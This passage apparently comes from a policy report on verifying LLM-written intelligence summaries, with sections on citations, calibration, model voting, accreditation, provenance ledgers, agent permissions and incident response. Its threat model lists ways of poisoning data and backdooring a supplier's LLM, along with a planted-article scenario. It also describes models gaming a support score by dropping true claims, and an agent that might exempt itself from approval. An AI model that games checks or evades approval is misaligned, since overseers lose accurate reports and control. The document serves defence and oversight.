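When a citation names only a document, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. A stricter design attaches a word-for-word quotation to each claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which studies LLMs' medical answers, separates three checks: whether every claim has a quotation, whether the quotation matches the source exactly, and whether it fully supports the claim.

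Ordinary software can do the second check by searching the passage for the exact words, which exposes any invented quotation. The third check needs judgement, but the layout makes it much quicker. If the summary reads "The 4th Brigade will move to the border" and the quotation beneath it reads "the 4th Brigade may move to the border", an analyst can spot the changed word in seconds. If quotations cut the time to verify a summary from 20 minutes to five, verifying all 200 summaries in the earlier example would take 23 hours instead of 73.

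A quotation can still mislead by starting too late. For example, a summary might quote an officer as saying "the 4th Brigade may move to the border" but omit the opening words, "According to one source". The screen should therefore show the sentences around each quotation. For an intercepted call, it should also link to the recording, because a quotation can match the machine translation exactly even if the translation is wrong.

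Models are much better at finding a relevant page than at citing one that supports their claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 LLMs that search the web and write reports with citations. For 12 of them, more than 94 per cent of links worked, and the leading models' pages were relevant over 80 per cent of the time. But scores for whether the cited page supported the claim ranged from 24 per cent, for an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, to 77 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.5. Fewer than half of the open-source models produced cited reports at all, which matters to an agency that wants to run a model on its own computers. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) cites an evaluation in which newer systems got most citations right but supported their claims less completely in longer answers.

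Results are better when the collection is small and clean. The survey by Palmieri and colleagues found only one fabrication rate for a complete open-source intelligence system, 4 per cent. The system gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passages from a knowledge base built for the purpose. Its citations were 96 per cent accurate, and it completed 89 per cent of its tasks. The test data were private, so nobody else can repeat the test, and the survey treats the 4 per cent rate as the best that can be expected under favourable conditions.

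Even 4 per cent is a lot in a document that makes many claims. The survey defines the measure as the share of statements in the output that are fabricated or unsupported. At that rate, if errors were independent, a half-page summary with 20 statements would have a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one such statement (1 − 0.96²⁰). Newer models may do better, but more than twenty studies in the survey name fabrication as a concern and only this one measured it in such a system.

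Quotations also do not explain why a model made a claim. Practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief warn that a model's account of its own reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached a conclusion. A system that writes first and looks for quotations afterwards may find one that happens to fit. The quotation is still useful evidence for the claim, but an analyst shouldn't treat it as the model's reason for making it.

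### Checking claims one by one

A checking program can split a finished summary into single claims, search the sources for evidence on each, and have a model judge whether the evidence supports it. The program then corrects or deletes the claims that fail, or sends them to an analyst. Palmieri and colleagues describe one such method, Verify-and-Edit, which improved accuracy by 4.5 and 5.9 per cent on two sets of general-knowledge questions that require several steps of reasoning. Nobody has shown the same gain on intelligence summaries.

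The judging model limits what this can achieve. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that even models trained specially to decide whether a source supports a claim level off at an F1 of about 0.8. As with detectors that score whole summaries, most flags will be false alarms. If one claim in 20 is unsupported and the judge is right about 80 per cent of supported and unsupported claims alike, it will flag about five supported claims for each unsupported one it catches. Deleting every flagged claim would remove a fifth of the supported claims, so it is safer to send flagged claims to an analyst.

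Scoring by the share of supported claims also rewards models for omitting true claims and being vague. A summary with nine supported claims out of ten scores 90 per cent. If the model drops the unsupported claim and a difficult but true one, the summary scores 100 per cent but is less informative. Replacing "the 4th Brigade may move to the border this week" with "military activity may occur in the region" has a similar effect, because almost any report supports the vaguer sentence. Testers can counter this by listing the facts a good summary must contain and scoring how many appear.

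The timing of the check matters too. In the Canadian study, the best models most often failed because one wrong answer spoiled the answers that depended on it. If a summariser wrongly identifies a caller as the brigade's commander, it may read everything the caller says afterwards as an order. Checking after each step can stop such an error before the model builds on it, whereas checking only the finished text means untangling several wrong claims at once.

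Palmieri and colleagues consider a verification process complete if it compares several sources, tracks provenance and detects adversarial content. No paper in the survey proposes such a process. Agencies may have built one in secret, but published research contains no tested design for them to copy.

### Stated confidence that matches accuracy

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about four in five of the statements it marks "80 per cent" should be true. An LLM's token probabilities do not provide this, because they apply to individual tokens rather than whole statements. The model can give "Thursday" a probability of 97 per cent in a sentence that is wrong because of the word "will".

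A summary of the intercepted call involves two probabilities. The chance that the brigade will move depends on the officer's source, while the chance that the summariser has reported the officer correctly depends on the phone line, the transcript and the translation. If a program merges the two into one percentage, the analyst can't tell whether to look for another source or replay the recording.

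The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability estimates. For each forecast, take the stated probability p and an outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and average

(p − o)²

over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose an analyst or a model makes 100 forecasts at 80 per cent and 60 come true. The score is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28. Stating 60 per cent each time would have scored 0.24, and stating 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, so the overconfident forecasts were worse than an even guess.

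Practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief propose recording each judgement as structured data when an analyst makes it, leaving it unrevised, and scoring it once the outcome is known. They accept that this measures accuracy but does not by itself improve it, and that they have not yet shown results over a long period. Doing so will take time, because an agency needs about 250 forecasts marked 80 per cent, all with known outcomes, to check whether such forecasts come true between 75 and 85 per cent of the time. Some intelligence questions never get a clear answer. In other cases the forecast changes the outcome, for example if it leads the government to reinforce the border and the neighbouring state then calls off its planned move.

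A classifier can also be calibrated without being useful. If one message in ten is relevant, a classifier that gives every message a 10 per cent chance of being relevant is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot separate the relevant messages from the rest.

### Permission to answer "not enough evidence"

A summariser that can decline to answer needs a confidence threshold, which should depend on how harmful a wrong answer would be. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when it is at least 90 per cent confident. This works only if its confidence is calibrated. If the answers it marks "90 per cent" are right only 70 per cent of the time, three in ten of them will pass the threshold and be wrong.

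The Canadian study shows how the balance has shifted between generations of models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong answer | Gave up | Ran out of turns | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 19% | 26% | under 1% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 24% | 7% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 15% | under 1% | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 11% | 2% | 5% | 12% |

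The newer models hardly ever gave up and were also wrong less often. But wrong answers made up 77 per cent of GPT-5's failures, compared with 42 per cent of GPT-4o's. A person reading GPT-5's answers would therefore see fewer errors but get less warning when it failed.

The researchers had checked that every question could be solved from the material, so the study cannot show whether a model declines to answer when it should. A test for that needs to mix answerable questions with ones whose answers are missing from the passages. Testers should report unnecessary refusals as well as unsupported answers, because a model told to be careful may reject good evidence, as the experiments on news from after the models' training showed.

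The wording of the refusal also matters, because "no date is known" is a broader claim than "the thirty passages give no date". In the border example, 1,000 items passed triage and the LLM read thirty. A useful answer would add that 970 flagged items remain unread, so that the analyst can widen the search instead of concluding that no date exists.

### Combining models

Several models can vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a passage supports a claim. If three models are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when at least two of them err:

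3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7 per cent.

If three models each err on 5 per cent of items, and they all err on the same items, a majority vote is also wrong 5 per cent of the time, which is no better than a single model. Voting can even increase the error rate. If exactly two of the three models err on every difficult item, the majority is wrong 7.5 per cent of the time.

Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose bad phone lines make all three models err on the same 3 per cent of items, and their other errors are independent. The majority will be wrong 3.1 per cent of the time, and adding more models can't bring this below 3 per cent. The log study gives a reason to expect shared errors, since Anand and colleagues found that models tended to treat unusual file names and bursts of activity as signs of an attack. If all the voting models share this tendency, they will unanimously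 label harmless but unusual activity an attack.

An agency can measure how much its models' errors overlap by testing them on items with known answers. If three models each have a 5 per cent error rate and their errors are independent, all three would be wrong on about one item in 8,000. If all three are instead wrong on ten items out of 1,000, their errors overlap heavily, and the agency would do better to replace one model with a different kind of check, such as a comparison with phone metadata.

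Reviewers can also use disagreement between models to choose which items to check. If their errors were independent, the three models would disagree on about 14 per cent of items. Checking these is manageable for 200 questions (about 29) but not for 50,000 (about 7,100). Running a single model three times measures its consistency, but is no substitute for comparing three models, because it may make the same mistake each time. Jajodia and colleagues ran two models three times each on settings meant to make the output repeatable, and the scores still varied, especially GPT-4o's on harder tasks.

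Summaries are harder to combine than yes-or-no answers because two good ones may share few words. A program would have to split them into claims and count how many models made each one. Keeping only majority claims would remove many inventions, but it would also drop a detail that only one model included, such as the hospital sending its patients home. It is therefore better to have an analyst check claims made by only one model than to treat them as errors.

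### Accreditation and layered reporting

Hughes and colleagues propose a formal accreditation programme to decide which AI systems are good enough to use in British intelligence assessment. Systems would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and come with a record of their biases and what the developers did about them. PHIA would help write the principles, and government technical experts would supply the knowledge needed for testing.

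Each organisation would test its own systems on its own problems, and the programme would accredit the organisation's testing process rather than approve every use centrally. This fits the evidence that performance depends on the task, and it lets an organisation change models without starting again. However, managers who have already paid for a system would be in charge of judging it, so outside reviewers would need to repeat some of the tests. An approval also applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test, so Hughes and colleagues call for continuous monitoring, which drift detection can partly provide.

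In June 2024 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, announced a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models. These models are easier to accredit than summarisers because experts can usually agree on whether an image contains a tank, while the same set of passages can have many acceptable summaries.

Hughes and colleagues recommend reporting to ministers in layers. The main assessment would stay readable for people without technical training, with details of the system's performance and limits available on request. PHIA would set standard terms for AI-related caveats. Before the most serious decisions, experts could offer ministers a short optional briefing on the system's weak points.

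In the brigade example, the first layer might be "The 4th Brigade is likely to move this week. Our confidence is low because the claim comes from one source, in a call that a machine transcribed and translated." The second would give the error rates for that language and type of call. This division works only if the first layer includes the machine's role. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified its cargo, so they had no reason to request technical details.

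### The argument over speed

The main objection to such a programme is the delay it would cause. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, promised that the CIA would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct" and would not "make perfect the enemy of good". He said that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine months of security assessment, by which time the technology was out of date. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months and has made nearly 400 in half a year. William Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, similarly warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice.

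The test results support part of this argument. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully solved four of the 25 security incidents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved eight. Slow approval also causes errors, because an agency that took three years to approve a model would be using one that made many more mistakes than its successors.

"Course correct" is the weaker part, because it assumes the agency will notice its mistakes. False reassurance, unlike a false alarm, prompts no action that would expose the mistake. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion article, argues that intelligence agencies should offer rigorous methods where others compete on speed. Here the agency needs some of that rigour before it can move fast safely, because tests with known answers are one of the few ways to discover false reassurance.

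The two aims conflict less than the speeches and articles suggest. The delays Ratcliffe lists come from purchasing and security assessment, not from measuring accuracy. Ten analysts could check 1,000 summaries in about a working week, and all 18 combinations of language, source type and period in about four months, within his six-month target. They could do much of this during the purchase.

The agency can also match the amount of testing to the use. If a tool helps analysts find documents that they then read, they will notice many of its errors, and a short trial may be enough. A system that filters out messages before anyone reads them, or that writes the key judgements for a commander, needs test results for each condition before it goes into use. Ratcliffe says that people will still decide which path to follow. They need to know the error rates before they do.

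## Limiting the damage from attacks and failures

Testing reduces serious errors but does not eliminate them, and it cannot cover attacks that opponents have not yet invented. Engineers designing a resilient system therefore assume that some incoming material is hostile and some summaries are wrong. They try to limit how far errors spread and to make them quicker to notice and easier to undo.

The main official advice on data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with the FBI and cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It covers compromised data from suppliers, maliciously modified data and data drift together because many of the same precautions apply to all three. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the NSA co-wrote, extended such advice to AI agents.

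### A threat model for the border summariser

A threat model sets out who could attack a system, what they could alter and what they would gain. Pandey and Bhujang wrote one for their study of security logs. Their attacker can send requests to public servers but has no password and cannot change stored log entries. The attacker knows that an LLM reads the logs, but not what instructions it has.

The border summariser has more sources, and each is open to different people.

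| Source | Who can write into it | What they could gain | First step they reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored phone lines | The neighbouring state's officers | False reassurance, or a classifier that learns the wrong lesson | Transcription |
| Web pages and social media | Anyone | A planted story, a hidden instruction or a flood of junk | Triage |
| Informants' reports | The informant, or a service that controls him | A lie that carries a human witness's authority | Retrieval |
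| Partner agencies' reports | Anyone who has deceived the partner | One claim that seems to come from two agencies | Retrieval |
| The supplier's LLM | Anyone whose text entered its training data | A slant that appears on a trigger | Writing |
| The agency's own past summaries | Anyone who got a claim into an earlier summary | A false claim that returns under the agency's name | Retrieval |

Attackers can poison data most cheaply through the web. The NSA cites research in which attackers could have poisoned one large public dataset for about $60 by buying expired web addresses listed in it. Text on the web can also reach the supplier's LLM. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* notes that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service uses commercial models, whose developers train them partly on public text.

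A threat model should also cover what an opponent can read. Palmieri and colleagues note that when an agency uses a commercial cloud model, every question passes through another organisation's computers. An opponent who obtained those questions would know which subjects to plant stories about.

NIST (2026) opened a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents for comment until 18 December, and it can serve as a checklist. It will help less with the officer's lie about leave, because that case involves no attack on a model.

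### Provenance kept to the final page

The NSA advises agencies to record provenance in a signed ledger where staff can add entries but nobody can change old ones unnoticed. Such ledgers rely on hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, altering an old entry means the later hashes no longer match.

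In the border system, each item would get a number when the agency collects it. The speech model, the translation model, the classifier, the search program and the LLM would each add an entry with their version number. Every sentence of the summary would list the numbers of the items it draws on. An analyst could then trace a sentence back to a call, or a call forward to every summary that used it. Without the forward trace, someone who discovers a planted document would have to search a week's output for sentences that may have come from it.

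The ledger could also give each informant a permanent number that hides his identity. Readers of the DIA's nearly 100 reports from Curveball would then have seen the same number on all of them.

A complete record doesn't make an item true. The NSA makes this point about content credentials, which are signed data attached to a photo or video that show its origin and any edits. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which cyber agencies from eight countries support, gives a similar warning about hashes.

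The experiments on copied reports measured part of the benefit. A note about a shared source helped the strongest model but not the two smallest. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the provenance display they recommend for analysts.

### Limits on what the reading model can do

Security engineers give each program only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the risk of ignoring it with an imaginary company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

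The LLM that reads the thirty passages needs to return text, but it does not need to send messages, delete records, write to the ledger or add anything to the search index. The limit on the index is easy to overlook because analysts like to search old summaries. If old summaries are searchable, a false claim in Tuesday's summary may come back on Wednesday as a source. The system should label summaries as derived text and let the LLM draw evidence only from the original items.

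This practice has the best evidence, since safeguards outside the model stopped nearly all the attacks on a browser agent. But that result covers the agent's actions, and nobody has published a comparable figure for false statements in a summary.

The agencies behind the 2026 guidance, including the NSA, also advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The DIA, however, is adapting ChatDIA, which runs on a top-secret network, for agents. The DIA may have good reasons, but work on that network is hard to describe as non-sensitive.

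### A second route to the raw material

Analysts also need access to the collected material without a model choosing or rewording it. They could have the original recordings, a search for exact words, and counts of active phones at a barracks. These can reveal what a summary has omitted.

Random reading rarely finds anything relevant, so it is better to give one analyst an hour a day to go through a fixed list, such as ten phone lines, the activity around the barracks and the hospital near the border. The analyst should write down what they find before opening the summary, so that the summary does not influence them.

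The main argument for this practice is an analogy with aircraft, which carry instruments that work independently of the autopilot. But the volunteers in the 1999 flight experiment had such instruments and still trusted the computer, so somebody has to be assigned to look at the raw material, not just given access to it.

### Corroboration before irreversible action

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that staff check the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources and that a human approve actions that are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this decision could exempt itself.

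Whether a check is worth the delay depends on four quantities. If p is the probability that the claim is wrong, q the chance that the check would expose the error, H the harm from acting on a false claim and D the cost of waiting, the check pays when

p × q × H > D.

If two in ten of the summaries that call for action are wrong and a check exposes four in five of those errors, the check will expose an error in 16% of these summaries. It is worth the delay when acting on a false claim would do more than about six times as much harm as waiting (1 / 0.16). Boarding a Chinese cargo ship by mistake would easily do that much harm.

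Corroboration has to come from a different origin, not from a second LLM that reads the same passages. The NSA suggests that developers who use data from the open web might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, since an attacker would have to poison them all. This test would stop an amateur more reliably than a state with a website network like Pravda.

The same rule should also apply to decisions to do nothing. Pandey and Bhujang propose barring a model from recommending inaction unless it cites explicit evidence that software can check. An intelligence agency could similarly require a second source before moving a satellite or an interpreter away from the border.

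The arithmetic of independent sources is sound, but no published study has measured how often corroboration rules prevent wrong decisions in intelligence agencies. The ship incident is one case where a late check worked.

### Red-teaming by people who know deception

In red-teaming, a friendly team attacks the system to find its weaknesses. The public contest on prompt injection showed how well this can work. But engineers who test a summariser tend to test the software, while an officer who has run double agents would also think to keep every real order off any line the enemy is monitoring.

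Such a team could have a week to achieve one objective, such as making the border desk believe that the 4th Brigade is on leave. It would use only the access that the threat model gives an outsider. The agency would record whether the summaries changed, how many hours passed before somebody noticed, and how they detected the deception. The ledger would mark every planted item so that staff could remove it afterwards, and a referee would ensure that no real decision relied on the planted items.

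Published research offers little guidance on how well this works against deception, because the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed tested agents only under benign conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that current evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and vary between scenarios, so a system that passes one exercise may fail a slightly different one.

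### Returning to an earlier version

The eight-country guidance recommends a registry of model versions that staff have tested and approved, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends being able to return to a version known to behave well. A summariser's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its search index and the labelled file its classifier relies on, so the agency has to store dated copies of those too. A downloaded model stays on the agency's computers, but the supplier of a cloud model may withdraw an old version, leaving the agency unable to return to it.

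Staff must also know how far back to go. The NSA's rule of thumb is that slow, gradual changes in performance are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. The rule works for attackers who want quick results, but it would fail at the border desk. Officers talked about real sugar all summer to retrain the classifier, and an agency following the rule would treat that attack as drift. It would also mistake a new dialect for an attack if refugees brought it into the traffic in a single week.

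If engineers discover the sugar trick in October, restoring the June classifier would also discard everything the classifier has learned since then about other subjects. A better option is to use the ledger to retrain it without the messages from the suspect lines. The engineers then need to test the retrained classifier on reference data that the opponent could not have reached, because, as NCSC-NZ notes, a comparison is invalid if the reference data were poisoned.

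Software companies routinely restore earlier versions, which is the main reason to expect that doing so would work here. Restoring an earlier version fixes the files but doesn't correct what readers already believe, so staff also have to tell everyone who read the bad summaries that they were wrong.

### Incident reporting and a return to manual work

In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the US cyber defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the text refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order told US agencies to use that term for AI. NSA (2026) calls the practices particularly crucial for those who protect national security systems.

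The definition of an incident given in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* is narrower than a summariser's user might expect. It covers only significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls. An action caused by a prompt injection or a planted backdoor counts as instructed, so it is excluded. The best-known failure of an AI-written intelligence report, in which a chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo, would apparently not qualify either, because the chatbot took no uninstructed action that compromised controls.

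Several of the practices would still transfer well. Staff preserve the evidence, cross-check the facts with a model from a different family, and replay the incident after the repair to see whether the new controls would have caught it. The document also defines a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. An intelligence agency could similarly define a near miss as any false claim that reached a reader because of AI but that somebody stopped in time.

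Agencies also need to tell one another about attacks and failures. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop in May, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange in several directions, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body. An agency that finds a planted website needs to share that information within hours, because its partners may be summarising the same site. Aviation has long collected reports of near misses from pilots for the same purpose, but there is no evidence yet on how well such sharing works for intelligence summaries.

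Rehearsals help show who would contact whom during an incident. SecurityWeek describes a US exercise in which more than 50 government and industry experts worked through an AI incident. The exercise dealt with attacks or faults that disrupt a system's behaviour. A summariser that faithfully repeats a planted story is behaving normally, so an intelligence agency would have to rehearse that case separately.

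The last resort is to switch the summariser off. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends systems that stop and call a human when uncertain, or that keep part of their function when something breaks. In the border example, ten analysts can read only a tenth of the week's items by hand, so the plan for working without the summariser has to list the sources they would read first. The analysts also need to practise, since people lose skills they don't use. They could work by hand for one day a month while the summariser runs with its output hidden, then compare the two sets of summaries to learn what each missed.

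### One planted article over a week

Suppose the neighbouring state publishes an article on a local news site on a Monday morning, saying that the 4th Brigade's barracks have closed for two weeks because the boilers failed and that the soldiers have gone home. Reworded versions appear on two other sites on Tuesday. The article contains no hidden instruction, so no defence against prompt injection stops it. The border desk issues two summaries a day, and without countermeasures all ten that week would report the closure. On Friday afternoon a commander plans to send the battalion guarding the border to an exercise elsewhere.

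| Practice | What it does | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance, with a program that detects rewrites | Shows that the three articles have one origin | Tuesday | A few minutes per summary |
| Limits on the reading model | Keep Tuesday's summaries from returning as evidence | Wednesday | None once built |
| Second route | An analyst sees that the soldiers' phones are still at the barracks | Thursday morning, after six summaries | One hour a day |
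| Forward trace and rollback | Finds the six summaries, removes the articles from the index and lets staff correct the text | Thursday | Two hours |
| Incident report | A partner agency finds the article in its own summaries | Thursday afternoon | Half an hour |
| Manual work | Keeps the desk running while engineers clean the index | Thursday afternoon | Fewer items read |
| Corroboration | If the phone check failed, a satellite image would show full car parks | Friday, before the battalion leaves | One image and half a day's wait |
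| Red-teaming | Could have exposed the weakness with new websites | The previous spring | Four people for two weeks a year |

Only the phone count and the satellite image show that the story is false, and the article cannot affect the source of either. The state could defeat the phone check by driving the soldiers' phones to their home towns, but that would take far more effort than publishing an article, and the satellite might still photograph the soldiers.

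Tracking provenance does not reveal any problem with the original article, but without it the clean-up could take days, and the commander might believe that three outlets had confirmed the closure. Corroboration would have come too late for the first ten readers but in time for the battalion. Corroboration might never have happened if nobody had planned to move troops on Friday, so the daily check matters even though it covers only a small part of the traffic.

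### The objection about speed

Agencies bought these systems to save time, and each practice reduces the time saved. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised in January 2026 to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, by contrast, advise organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until standards mature.

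These practices take less staff time than you might expect from the list. Suppose the team in the earlier example needs its 200 summaries every week, which would take 100 hours to write by hand.

| Task | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Reading the 200 machine-written summaries | 6.7 |
| Checking the ten that would lead to action | 3.3 |
| Second route, one hour a day | 5 |
| One day a month of manual work | 4.3 |
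| Red-teaming, spread over the year | 6.2 |
| Total | 25.5 |

The desk still saves about 75 of the 100 hours, compared with 93 if it only reads the summaries. These figures leave out the cost of building the ledger. A small desk would have to share a red team with others.

Delay is a more serious objection than staff time, because a ship can leave or a missile launcher can move while someone looks for a second source. But checks can often run during preparations that commanders can still reverse. In the ship incident, turning the aircraft back wasted fuel and caused embarrassment. If the rule had required someone to open the cargo manifest as soon as planning began, the check would not have delayed the boarding.

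Checking a target while preparing to strike it works only if somebody can still cancel the strike. It helps little when a system produces targets faster than analysts can check them. An agency then has to find more checkers or strike fewer targets, and a faster summariser makes the shortage of checkers worse. Commanders may have felt this pressure in the first days of the war with Iran, when they set aside alerts about old records.
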